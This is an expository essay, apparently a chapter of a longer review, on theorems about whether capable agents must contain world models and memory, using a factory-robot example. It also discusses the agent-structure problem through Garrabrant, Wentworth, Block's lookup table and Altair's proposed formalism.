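For an optimal robot and P = 0.5, this bound is 0.06 for 50 attempts, only slightly better than the main formula's 0.07. For 5,000 attempts it is 0.0006, compared with 0.007 from the main formula. Both bounds are cautious. With 50 attempts and P = 0.5, the investigator's estimate would actually be off by 0.01 if the robot were optimal, and by at most 0.05 if its regret could reach 0.5.

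The bound is least informative about rare events. Suppose the wrench slips and hits the robot's camera once in 1,000 turns. For n = 101, the theorem allows an error of 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. An optimal robot betting on the number of slips in 50 turns would bet on none, just as it would if the wrench could never slip. Its bet would change only at 693 turns, when at least one slip becomes more likely than none. Richens and colleagues conclude that, for any finite depth, there can be unlikely transitions that the agent doesn't have to learn. The recovered model may therefore fail to predict rare accidents.

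### Agents that can do without

For n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. This might have been only a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues examined agents whose goals all concern the next step. Their Theorem 2 shows that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no limit on any single transition probability, as the choice between wrench and pliers suggested.

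In the proof's hypothetical factory, every tool works equally well. Any tool the robot picks is then as good as the others for any immediate goal, whether the tools loosen a bolt 10 per cent of the time or 90. We therefore can't rule out any success rate from the robot's choices.

The policy may still carry some information about the factory. If an optimal robot picks the wrench over the pliers, the wrench must be at least as likely to work. An informal post, *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, measures this information for an agent that maximizes a single reward over time. If someone starts out knowing nothing about the environment, an optimal policy gives them log₂ m bits per state, where m is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to specify 100 probability distributions. According to the post, this result is far from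 showing that the information inside the agent has the structure of a world model.

Long goals are not enough by themselves either. Suppose the owner only asked the robot to visit a series of places, with no deadline. Because every state is reachable, a robot that wandered at random would get to each of them with probability 1 without knowing anything about the factory. The goals in the proof instead specify what must happen immediately after an action, many times over.

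This raises a suspicion similar to the one about the causal theorem. Choosing an arm amounts to judging how likely a bolt is to come loose, so it may not be surprising that a robot that chooses well knows the probability. Richens and colleagues describe the goals as simple either-or navigation tasks and expect that many other sets of tasks would also suffice, but they have not yet identified sets that look more like ordinary work. Until someone does, a robot's good record at repairs and deliveries is weaker evidence of a world model than the paper's title suggests.

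### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each record length.

They tested these agents with a simpler kind of goal, which an agent can achieve through either an unbroken run of successes or an unbroken run of failures. If a bolt comes loose with probability 0.7, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.028, two failures in a row 0.09, and three failures 0.027. An optimal robot would therefore choose two failures over ten successes, but ten successes over three failures. The method uses these two choices to estimate the probability at about 0.72.

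All the agents failed some goals completely at every depth tested, so their worst-case regret was 1. The theorem guaranteed nothing about such agents, but the method still worked. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.031 with goals up to depth 200 or more. For agents trained on 500 steps, it stayed at about 0.155 regardless of goal depth. The error also fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average regret to 0.04.

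The result is less surprising given that each agent built an explicit model from its record and bet on whichever run that model made more likely. The experiment shows that an investigator can recover a model from an agent that has one without examining the agent's internals. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one. Richens and colleagues propose trying the method on agents that other researchers have recently built, which can follow new goals of the kind in the theorem.

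The remaining errors probably come from the agents themselves. A record of 10,000 steps contains on average 100 observations of each combination of state and action. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, and the error of the recovered models levelled off at about that value.

### What the investigator has to know already

The recovery method works out an agent's world model from its policy and goals. Two older methods use the same three elements: planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a world model and a policy.

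| Method | Starts with | Works out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | environment and goal | policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | environment and policy | goal |
| Recovery of a world model | goal and policy | environment |

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers usually need to observe the agent in several environments, because many goals would lead to the same behaviour in any one of them. Similarly, inferring an environment from an agent's behaviour usually requires observing the agent pursue several goals. The investigator knows the robot's goals, having set them, and the regret bound guarantees that the robot pursues them. If an agent came with its own goal, the investigator would again need further assumptions, as Levine noted.

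The statistician Leonard Savage's representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, it acts as if it had particular beliefs and a particular utility function. These beliefs describe the agent's choices, and may be quite wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent succeeds at its goals, which lets them recover the probabilities of the actual environment.

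Another version of the result is closer to Savage's. If an agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own model, whether or not that model is true, the same method recovers that model with the same limit on the error. This version needs only the action the agent takes, whereas Savage needs a ranking of all its options. However, it assumes that the agent has a model. The agents in the experiment satisfied this assumption perfectly, which explains why the method worked even though they sometimes failed completely. An investigator who recovers a model from an unfamiliar robot therefore needs separate evidence that the robot is competent before treating the model as a description of the factory, because the model may describe only what the robot believes.

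### New goals and new environments

A robot that can achieve every goal in its own factory may still know less than a robot that can also cope when the factory is rebuilt. Suppose a warning lamp is usually lit when a motor is hot and dark when it is cool, and a technician rewires the lamp to stay lit. If the motor's heat used to light the lamp, the rewiring doesn't change how often the motor is hot. But if the lamp's faulty circuit heated the motor, the motor will now be hot more often, and the robot may need a different plan. The doctor faced the same problem with the drug and the lack of B12.

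The transition function of the old factory gives the probability of every combination of lamp and motor after each action. A robot could use it to plan the best route to any goal there. But these probabilities are the same whichever way the causal arrow points, so the robot can perform perfectly in the old factory without knowing the direction. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent must know the direction to adapt to every local intervention. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

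The transition function contains some causal knowledge, since it gives the effects of the robot's own actions. It leaves out the direction of influence between things that change in the same time step. If the lamp instead came on one step after the motor got hot, the delay would normally show up in the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent with many goals needs. They suggest that abilities might form a hierarchy according to the causal knowledge they require, like Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions.

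### Need, contain or be

General agents "need" world models in the conference paper's title and "contain" them in the later version's title. The conference version's introduction goes further, with the claim that general agents "are" world models. All three claims rest on the same proof, which shows that the policy determines a model.

A robot that follows a printed table shows how little containing a world model may involve. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. A table that gives the best first move for each probability, with 50 attempts and every value of k from 0 to 50, has 102,000 entries, each "left" or "right". The robot looks up its first move, wanders until it reaches the right state, takes the required action and wanders again. It achieves every goal that the proof uses, and it calculates nothing. An investigator could recover all 2,000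 probabilities from the table and use them to plan for goals that the table doesn't list, but the robot has no way to plan for them. It contains a world model only in the sense that the probabilities can be worked out from its table.

The recovered probabilities must come from the robot rather than the investigator, because the recovery method is the same for every agent and every environment that meets the assumptions, and its only source of information about the probabilities is the policy. Richens and colleagues contrast this with a common way of studying neural networks, in which researchers train a small additional program to translate a network's internal activity into states of the world. They may then be unable to tell whether the knowledge was in the network or in the added program. The result is also much stronger than the doorstop's "belief" about its door, because one can check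 each recovered probability against the factory.

As with the doctor, the investigator supplies the vocabulary, which here consists of the states and actions that define the goals. The robot may internally divide up the factory quite differently.

Richens and colleagues infer that in any agent with sufficiently general abilities "the world model must be in there". This is true of the agent as a whole, but not necessarily of what it is doing at any one moment. When the table robot receives the goal with k = 6, it reads a single entry, "right". An engineer who examined its workings at that moment would not find the probability, 0.7, which can only be recovered by comparing the robot's responses to many goals.

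The table works because the proof needs so few goals. A robot that met the theorem's full assumption would have to handle every goal of depth n, and Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n. A table covering all of them would be too large to print for even moderately long goals, so a real robot with this ability would need something more compact. That makes a usable model more plausible, but the argument relies on storage limits, which the theorem doesn't mention.

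The method can also miss a model that the agent has. A robot might know the factory well but plan badly. Its regret would then be high, and the investigator might recover very little of what it knew.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that developers should therefore consider building explicit models. The first claim follows for agents that meet the assumptions, if "model-free" means lacking the information in a world model. It doesn't follow that developers should stop using model-free training, which might be the most efficient way to get that information into the agent.

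The assumptions also require the robot to make the right first move before it has tried anything. A robot allowed to practise could start without knowing how often bolts come loose and learn this as it worked. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn some things while working wherever nobody can model the environment well enough beforehand. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* addresses the related case of an agent that isn't told which task it faces.

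## What agents must remember, and how much a narrow agent must know

The theorem about agents with many goals applies only if the robot keeps its regret within the limit on every goal, never chooses at random, and sees the full state of the factory. In 2026 several researchers dropped or weakened these conditions. They found that an agent still has to carry information about its world, but the amount and kind depend heavily on the tasks.

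### Average performance and random choices

Nayebi reduces the problem to a single bet. Suppose the robot must bet either that an event will happen or that it won't. Let m be the distance of the event's probability from one half. The better bet then succeeds with probability ½ + m, and the worse bet with probability ½ − m. The two differ by 2m, so if the robot makes the worse bet with probability w, the regret formula used earlier for the repair and the engineer gives

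δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

If m is 0.3, the fraction 4m/(1 + 2m) is 0.75, so a robot with a regret of 0.06 bets wrongly 8 per cent of the time. If m is only 0.02, a robot with the same regret bets wrongly 78 per cent of the time.

The formula covers robots that choose at random, because w can be any probability. It also works for averages. For example, suppose half of the robot's bets have an m of at least 0.3, and its average regret over all bets is 0.06. On that half, it bets wrongly at most 16 per cent of the time on average.

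Nayebi applies this to the goals in which the robot raises its left arm to bet on at most k successes and its right arm to bet on more than k. The investigator now adds up, over every k, the probability that the robot raises its right arm, instead of looking for the k at which it switches arms. With ten turns of the wrench and a success rate of 0.7, an optimal robot raises its right arm for k = 0 to 6, so the total is 7. The investigator subtracts one half and divides by ten to get 0.65, the same estimate as before. A robot that wavered near the switch, raising its right arm 60 per cent of the time at k = 6 and 40 per cent at k = 7, would give the same total.

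One part of the limit on the average error of these estimates shrinks as the goals get longer, but the other part is always at least as large as the average regret. Longer goals therefore can't make up for poor performance, although they could when the robot had to meet a limit on regret for every goal. A robot with low average regret may still fail completely at all the goals that concern a few particular transitions, and an investigator will then learn nothing about those transitions, however long the goals are.

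A robot that knows nothing about its environment can also have a low average regret. In a factory with 20 states, the 20 transition probabilities for each state and action add up to 1, so they average 0.05. A robot that always bet on "at most k" would be wrong only when k was below the typical number of successes, which is small for most transitions. On long goals, its average regret would be at most about 0.05. In a large environment, then, average regret has to be far below one divided by the number of states before it is much evidence that a robot knows its environment. Nayebi's theorems about partial observability guard against such robots by requiring that "yes" and "no" each be the confident answer to a minimum share of the questions.

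Cifuentes lets the robot choose at random but keeps the limit on regret for every goal, and sets it below one half to rule out a robot that just tosses a coin. With 50 attempts and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.11 for a robot with no regret and 0.18 for one whose regret may reach 0.4. For a robot that never chooses at random, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.09. In both cases the error falls towards zero as goals get longer. Cifuentes finds it natural that robots that choose at random reveal less, because random methods often succeed with less understanding. For example, the Miller–Rabin test uses random trials to check whether a number is prime, and relies on simpler mathematics than the efficient non-random method.

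The goal "at most six of ten turns succeed, or more than six do" is short in English, but writing it in the formal language means listing all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes proves that simpler goals with only two alternatives are also enough, like the unbroken runs of successes or failures in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. If the robot never chooses at random and its regret is below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in their main formula.

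Even a perfect record of the transition probabilities leaves some questions about causes open. Suppose a wrench and a pair of pliers each loosen a stuck bolt half the time, depending on which way the floor shakes. In one factory, both tools work when the floor shakes left. In another, the wrench works when the floor shakes left and the pliers work when it shakes right. The transition probabilities are the same in both factories. But when the wrench fails, using the pliers instead would also have failed in the first factory and would have worked in the second. Nayebi uses a pair of environments like this to prove that an agent can be optimal on all the goals in the theorem even if its policy doesn't reveal what would have happened had it acted differently.

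### Bets about things the robot cannot see

Now suppose the robot is standing outside the engineer's office. The door is closed, and the robot can't see whether she is inside. The best action may depend on what the robot saw earlier, so it needs a memory.

Different hidden states and rules can produce the same observations, so an investigator can't always recover the hidden transition probabilities from the robot's behaviour. Nayebi therefore describes the robot's situation using tests. A test is a fixed series of actions and a set of results that count as a pass, such as "knock twice, and somebody answers". The probability of passing depends on everything the robot has observed and done so far. The predictive state is the list of these probabilities, one for each test. The robot bets on whether a test will pass, and the test's actions then follow regardless of the bet.

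On one morning the robot sees the engineer go into her office, and on another it sees her leave the building. Both times, it later sees the same closed door. A knock gets an answer with probability 0.8 on the first morning and 0.2 on the second. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet on an answer with the same probability, q. It then makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q on the first morning and q on the second. These average to one half for any q, so by the betting formula the robot's average regret is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375.

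This is the core of Nayebi's memory theorem, which considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and tests drawn from the robot's tasks. A bet counts as confident here if the probability is at least 0.3 away from one half. If the robot's average regret is 0.06, then at most 16 per cent of cases (0.06/0.375) can be ones where two histories call for opposite confident bets but the robot has the same memory for both. The theorem assumes nothing about how the memory works. It could be a written note, the activity of a neural network or a switch that the robot flips when the engineer leaves.

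The theorem shows that the robot must tell the two mornings apart, but not that it has the figures 0.8 and 0.2. Nayebi proves that asking about many tests can fail to recover such figures, even for an optimal robot.

Suppose a covered lamp is red with probability r, which is above one half, and otherwise green. Any action removes the cover, and the lamp never changes colour. Every test of the robot's future observations therefore depends only on whether "red every time" and "green every time" count as passes. The robot should bet on a pass exactly when "red every time" counts as one. Its bets are the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so nobody can recover r from them. With the stuck bolt, the investigator could ask about the number of successes in ten separate turns, but ten looks at the lamp give the same colour ten times.

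The remedy is to have the robot choose between winning if the lamp is red and winning a separate lottery with a known probability. An optimal robot prefers the lottery when that probability exceeds r. Suppose the investigator offers ten lotteries, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The robot prefers the lamp to nine of them if r is 0.9, and to six if r is 0.6. Dividing the number of lotteries it rejects by ten gives r in both cases.

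With K lotteries, Nayebi shows that the average squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is now the average regret over all the lotteries. With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for an optimal robot, but it may be as high as 0.15 for a robot whose average regret is only 0.01. The robot loses little by choosing wrongly when the lottery and the lamp are almost equally good, so its regret can be small even when the error is fairly large.

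The investigator has to repeat the procedure for every test and every history. But if the predictive state changes by a fixed linear rule after each action and observation, the investigator can recover that rule and calculate the rest. Nayebi expects this to be practical mainly for agents that follow a limited set of procedures and that the investigator can reset to the start.

Cifuentes also allows for partial observability, and reaches what sounds like a much stronger conclusion, that the investigator can recover the hidden transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the robot. This is because the goals refer to the true state of the factory. For example, a blindfolded robot might have to bet on how often a bolt will come loose by raising one arm or the other. It can then wander about and use its tools at random. It will eventually turn the wrench on a stuck bolt as often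 as the goal requires, and someone else can count the successes, so the robot may achieve the goal without finding out. Its only important decision is which arm to raise, and for that it needs to know how likely the bolt is to come loose.

Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains how it might fail. If the goals referred only to what the robot observed, a robot for which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. The blindfolded robot needs that knowledge only because someone who can see the factory sets its goals and judges the results. The theorem might also fail if the robot were penalized for slowness, because wandering at random would no longer be the best way to reach the bolt.

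### Two environments that look the same

The tasks in Nayebi's theorems are themselves predictions, so it is not very surprising that a robot must be able to predict to do well at them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* reaches a similar conclusion about memory from tasks in which the agent only has to act. The agent works in one of several environments and isn't told which, whereas in Richens and Everitt's causal theorem the investigator could describe each new ward to the doctor.

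Suppose the robot has to take a lift to the top floor. In one factory the upper button sends the lift up, and in another the wiring is reversed. The buttons look the same in both. The theorem applies if every sufficiently good policy is likely to pass through the same state in both factories, and no action in that state is right in both. Every right action must also be better than every wrong one by at least some fixed amount. If the lift had a third button that always went to the top floor, the robot would not need to remember which factory it was in.

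Comparing the reward lost through a wrong choice with the total loss allowed limits how often the robot can choose wrongly. Suppose the robot always reaches the lift, at step 10, and that a wrong choice there loses at least 0.5. Rewards lose 1 per cent of their value with each step, so that loss is worth about 0.45 when measured from the start. If the robot falls short of the best possible total by at most 0.05 in each factory, it can press the wrong button at most 0.05/0.45, or 11 per cent, of the time. Its choice depends only on its memory and its goal. Someone who could read the memory could therefore work out which button the robot was likely to press and use that to guess the factory correctly at least 89 per cent of the time.

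The researchers tested the idea in a small simulated world called ForkWorld. An agent walks along a corridor to a fork and has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, depending on its goal. In the "swapped" version, the up and down controls are reversed. The agent sees its position and its goal, but not which version it is in. It gains 1 for reaching the correct end and loses 0.01 for each move. An agent that guesses would succeed half the time, and the researchers state that no agent without memory can do better.

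They trained six kinds of agent, eight times each. Some were recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from each step to the next. After training, they tried to tell from each agent's internal activity at the fork which version of the world it was in. They also trained a small network to predict the agent's next position from that activity and its chosen action. The error in brackets comes from always predicting the most common next position.

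| Agent | Success rate | Version identified after first visit | Error in predicting next position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Remembers last three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, sees positions and own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
| No memory, told the version | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 (0.50) |
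| Recurrent, told the version | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 (0.52) |

The agent without memory did much worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its lack of memory explains why it couldn't beat 50 per cent, but not why it fell so far below. The researchers attribute the shortfall to contradictory training signals, which left the agent hesitating at the fork or retreating into the corridor. The recurrent agents were probably just harder to train. Their failures don't show that they lacked information, because a recurrent agent that knew the version from the start still succeeded only 78 per cent of the time.

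On the first visit to the fork, nobody could read the version from the activity of any agent that hadn't been told it, because the corridor is the same in both versions. These agents learned the version by trying an arm and coming back. The experiment therefore doesn't quite meet the conditions of the theorem, which compares the agent with the best policy for someone who already knows the version. On the first visit, these agents' memory can't differ between the versions, so by the theorem none of them can come close enough to that policy for the theorem to apply. The later visits show agents remembering what they need, but they illustrate the theorem rather than strictly test it.

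A second theorem in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* connects memory with a world model. It adds extra goals as probes. The value of an action for one of these goals is an expected result one step later, such as the probability that pressing the upper button takes the lift up. Anyone who can estimate all these values from the agent's memory can also approximately recover the transition probabilities at the agent's present position. But the theorem assumes that the memory contains enough to estimate the values and doesn't derive this from good performance, so the assumption is close to the conclusion. In ForkWorld, the agent that remembered its last three steps succeeded more often than the recurrent agent that saw only positions, but its next position could be predicted less accurately from its activity.

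### Tasks of several kinds

Nayebi derives three further results from the memory theorem by assuming more about how the tasks vary.

Suppose half of the robot's tests concern bolts and half concern the engineer. If its average regret is 0.06 overall, it can't be more than 0.12 on either half, because the regret on the other half can't be negative. The robot's memory must therefore preserve many of the distinctions that each kind of test requires. If only a tenth of the tests concern the engineer, the regret on those could be as high as 0.6. The upper limit on how often the robot confuses histories that those tests require it to distinguish then exceeds 100 per cent, so it doesn't constrain what the robot must remember about the engineer.

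Nayebi calls this informational modularity. Despite the name, the theorem doesn't establish that the agent has separate parts for separate jobs. A robot could mix everything it remembered about bolts and engineers into a single code and still meet the theorem's requirement, as long as the code preserved the distinctions.

The likely result of a test can also depend on conditions. A knock on the office door may usually get an answer during the day shift but usually not at night. If the robot can't see which shift it is, its memory must keep track of the shift wherever the difference reverses a confident bet. Nayebi compares such a record to an emotion, which can influence an animal's behaviour across many activities, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. The proof doesn't fully support this comparison, because a robot could meet the requirement with a separate note for each task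 instead of one record that affects them all.

The last result gives conditions under which two agents with different designs must have memories that match one to one, so that one might store "red", "amber" and "green" where the other stores 1, 2 and 3. Both agents must have regret arbitrarily close to zero on the same tests. Neither may make unnecessary distinctions: if two histories call for the same confident bets and leave the same tests too close to call, an agent's memory must be the same after both. If two histories differ in either way, the tests must include one on which their confident bets are opposite. A knock that gets an answer with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.5 after the other doesn't meet this condition, because betting on an answer is not a mistake after either history.

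Researchers have found that networks trained on increasingly general tasks develop representations that resemble each other and the activity in some brain areas. Nayebi offers the theorem as a possible explanation, which seems plausible for the distinctions that the tasks require. But the explanation assumes minimal memory, as Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem did, and two large networks could share all the distinctions their tasks require and still differ in what else they represent.

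### A robot with one purpose

Most robots don't have to handle thousands of different goals. Suppose the owner gives the robot a single reward, which assigns a number to each state of the factory, and asks it to collect as much reward as possible over time. Harwood and colleagues prove the figure in the informal post on optimal policies: with n states and m actions, the best policy gives an investigator who knows nothing about the factory exactly n log₂ m bits of information about it.

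The proof uses a symmetry. Suppose first that there is only one choice, between a wrench and a pair of pliers. For every possible factory in which the wrench is better, there is a mirror image in which the two tools have exchanged their effects and the pliers are better. Exact ties have zero probability, so if the investigator considers each factory as likely as its mirror image, each tool is the better one with probability one half. Learning that the robot uses the wrench rules out half of the possibilities, so it provides one bit of information.

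With m actions in each of n states, there are mⁿ policies that always take the same action in the same state. Swapping the effects of actions turns any factory where one of these policies is best into a factory where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share, 1/mⁿ, of the possible factories. Learning which policy is best therefore provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

With 20 states and 5 actions, a policy provides the 46 bits mentioned in the informal post. A full description of the factory takes 1,900 numbers, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 19 free probabilities. To learn even one bit about each of these numbers, the investigator would need to see the best policies for at least 41 different rewards. The gap is wider in larger environments. With 200 states and 5 actions, a policy provides 464 bits about 199,000 numbers.

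The answer doesn't depend on which reward the robot pursues, as long as some states are worth more than others. Harwood and colleagues prove this for rewards added up over a fixed period, for rewards that count for less the later they come, and for the long-run average. The answer does depend on what the investigator believes beforehand. An investigator who already thought the wrench was 90 per cent likely to be better would learn only 0.47 bits on average from seeing the robot's choice. The paper's appendices show that n log₂ m is exact for any starting beliefs that stay the same when the actions are relabelled, and is the most that a policy can provide for any other starting beliefs.

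The result covers only optimal, deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. Harwood and colleagues hope to extend it to slightly suboptimal agents and to agents with memory.

### Models of only part of the world

If one robot needs 46 bits and another needs 1,900 probabilities to some accuracy, it makes little sense to ask whether capable agents in general have "a world model". Most useful agents probably have something in between. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) study this middle ground for large language models in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An affordance is an action that a situation makes possible, such as turning a bolt. They use affordances to treat a language model as a partial model of the world, taking into account its limits as a full one. They aim to make search more efficient for agents that learn from rewards. A robot that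 planned a repair with such a model would need to predict what happens when it turns a bolt, but not what happens when it hits a window with the wrench.

Nayebi states the general principle that competence under uncertainty selects for the predictive structure that the tasks test. In the lamp example, a small change in the task changes how much the robot must know. To bet on red against green, the robot only has to know that red is more likely, but to choose between the lamp and a series of lotteries, it has to know how much more likely. The lamp, the robot's senses and the standard of performance are the same in both cases.

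To infer what an agent knows, an investigator must therefore specify which tasks the agent is competent at and how often each kind comes up. Even then, the principle gives only the minimum the agent must know. A robot that needs only a table of 20 actions to earn its single reward may still have a complete model of the factory, and its policy would not reveal that model.

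## Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

The theorems so far show what information a capable robot must carry, but not that it has a world model, a goal and a planner that uses both. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, one of the developers of logical induction, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, calls this the agent structure problem.

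### A table that acts like a planner

Suppose the factory robot gets one of ten possible sensor readings at each step, and each job lasts six steps. After each reading, the robot updates its estimate of the factory's state, predicts where each of its five actions would lead, and takes the most promising action. An engineer runs the robot's program on every possible series of readings and records the action it chooses each time in a table. A second robot looks up its readings so far in this table and takes the action listed there. The two robots have the same policy, so nobody could tell them apart by watching their actions.

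There are a million possible series of six readings. The table also needs rows for the shorter series the robot meets along the way, which brings the total to 1,111,110 rows. At three bits per action, the table takes up about 0.4 megabytes, which any phone could store. But each extra step makes it ten times larger. It needs about 400 gigabytes for jobs of 12 steps and about 40 million terabytes for jobs of 20 steps. The planning program stays roughly the same size, perhaps 10 kilobytes, however long the jobs are.

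In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a conversational version of this table, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a fixed length. He argues that two systems could be alike in all their actual and possible behaviour, yet only one of them be intelligent, because they process information differently. He accepts that intelligence could have more than one design, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because they think by quite different mechanisms from ours. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends judging intelligence by behaviour, but concedes that the possibility of memorized answers is the best argument against it.

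The usual reply to the lookup-table example is that nobody could build the table. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a table for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that such a table is finite, although it wouldn't fit inside the observed universe. The objection therefore has to be about resources rather than logical possibility.

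*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) adds that a system with a table can only interpolate naively when it meets an unfamiliar input or a new kind of goal. If a job runs to a seventh step, for example, the second robot has no row for it, whereas the first can keep planning. The paper also argues that any function that always selects the best action must already contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action, but this claim is too strong. A robot that always chooses the better of two tools must encode which one works more often, but it need not predict how often either will work.

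Dovetail thinks the question matters for safety whether the claim is true or false. If it is true, people could tell how agent-like a system is from its behaviour alone. If it is false, some systems could perform well in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. But a lookup table copied from a dangerous planner would do the same harm as the planner in every situation the table covers, so it would be safer only in other situations.

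### Garrabrant's question

Garrabrant did not regard a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because getting one might require something with an agent-like architecture. The engineer, for instance, needed a planner to fill in the table. A short program could print every possible table instead, but somebody would still have to find the right one, and with five actions and 1,111,110 rows, the number of possible tables has about 777,000 digits. Garrabrant therefore suggested extending the claim to say that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be some agent-like architecture in the program, in the history that produced it, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

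He thought his question was badly specified, and mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms in a way that made the claim true, useful and faithful to the original idea. Defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the claim trivial. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might have a world model and a goal, and search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. "World model" and "search" would then need definitions too.

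A reader asked about the *Sphex* wasp, which always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. The wasp doesn't search for a plan, but evolution selected among a great many ancestral wasps, which one could call a search. Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution. He also suspected that agency comes in degrees, and that evolution alone might not produce much more than wasp-like routines.

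### Wentworth's version

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) took up a version of the question for which Thomas Kwa had offered a $5,000 prize. The question is whether a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process, and whether that probability approaches 1 as the system gets larger or the selection stronger.

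Wentworth uses "search" to mean a process that takes in any problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it, not one that tries every possible action. Apart from random noise, only the problem and the plan pass between the search process and the rest of the system. Given both, the inner state of the search provides no further information about anything outside it. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket. The world model should have a boundary too. It takes in observations and answers queries from the search, though Wentworth leaves open what the queries look like.

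The table robot has no such parts, so a theorem that applies equally to it and the planner can't establish Wentworth's conclusion. He gives "zero credit" to results that show only equivalent behaviour, including the good regulator theorem and the usual coherence theorems. He also rules out frameworks in which the agent sees the full state of its environment, because people don't.

Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, explains why one might expect the claim to be true. A thermostat can keep a room's temperature steady as the weather changes. To keep it steady while a hostile civilization tries to cool the room, a system would have to predict attacks and work out how to counter unfamiliar ones, which seems to require both a model and a general method of solving problems. But Ruthenis adds that any process that lets a system predict and counteract such influences would be a world model "by definition".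 This brings back Garrabrant's worry about triviality, because the definition applies whether or not the process has a boundary.

Wentworth would accept a proof that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture in any one mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof would have to work in all such frameworks. He expects people to try to refute the claim with Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide non-trivial questions about what arbitrary programs compute. He wouldn't accept this, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. The same kind of argument would "prove" that learning is impossible if the function to be learned can be anything.

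This is reasonable if the aim is to learn about real systems, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Alex Flint asked whether one system that steers the world without a model or planning would be enough to refute it. Wentworth replied that it could be in principle, but that he might instead decide he had left something out of his description of the problem. Another commenter had already mentioned a black hole, which draws matter from far away into a small region and is mostly vacuum inside. Tightening the premise can exclude black holes, but if every counterexample leads to a tighter premise, the claim may end up covering only systems that people already regard as agents.

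### Altair's loose formalism

For a more rigorous treatment, Dovetail refers readers to Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). Altair led a small team that worked on the problem part-time in early 2024. The project was too short to prove a theorem, so he set out the pieces a proof would need.

- **Environments and programs.** An environment sends an observation to a program, which updates its internal state and returns an action. The environment then changes and sends another observation. Altair calls the programs "policies", but each has its own inner workings, so two of them can behave identically. The environments must be varied. In a maze without loops, for example, a program can reach the exit just by following the left wall.
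- **Performance.** Every program runs in every environment for t steps and receives a single score. The shortfall from the ideal score is δ.
- **Length.** Only programs with a description of at most n symbols remain in the running. This is meant to exclude lookup tables. The limit must leave room for at least one real agent.
- **Agent structure.** A function called struct gives each program a number from 0 to 1. An ideal agent, with a world model, a planner and a representation of its values, gets 1. A lookup table might get 0.

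Altair hopes to find a function ε such that every program π that meets the limits on length and shortfall after t steps satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

This is trivially true if ε is always 1. Ideally, ε would fall towards zero as the programs run longer and the permitted shortfall shrinks. Someone who knew a network's size, running time and performance could then calculate the least amount of agent structure it must have.

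To see how this would work, suppose that there are only four programs for the six-step job.

| Program | Size in kilobytes | Shortfall | Agent structure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planner | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Table copied from the planner | 417 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule of thumb | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Random choice | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A limit of 20 kilobytes removes the table. With a permitted shortfall of 0.05, the rule of thumb and the planner both remain, so the guaranteed amount of agent structure is zero. With a permitted shortfall of 0.01, only the planner remains, and the guaranteed amount is 1. Altair expects that agents will also outperform rules of thumb when the programs run for longer. We can check each program when there are only four, but Altair allows that among all programs of up to 20 kilobytes, many may perform perfectly without any agent structure.

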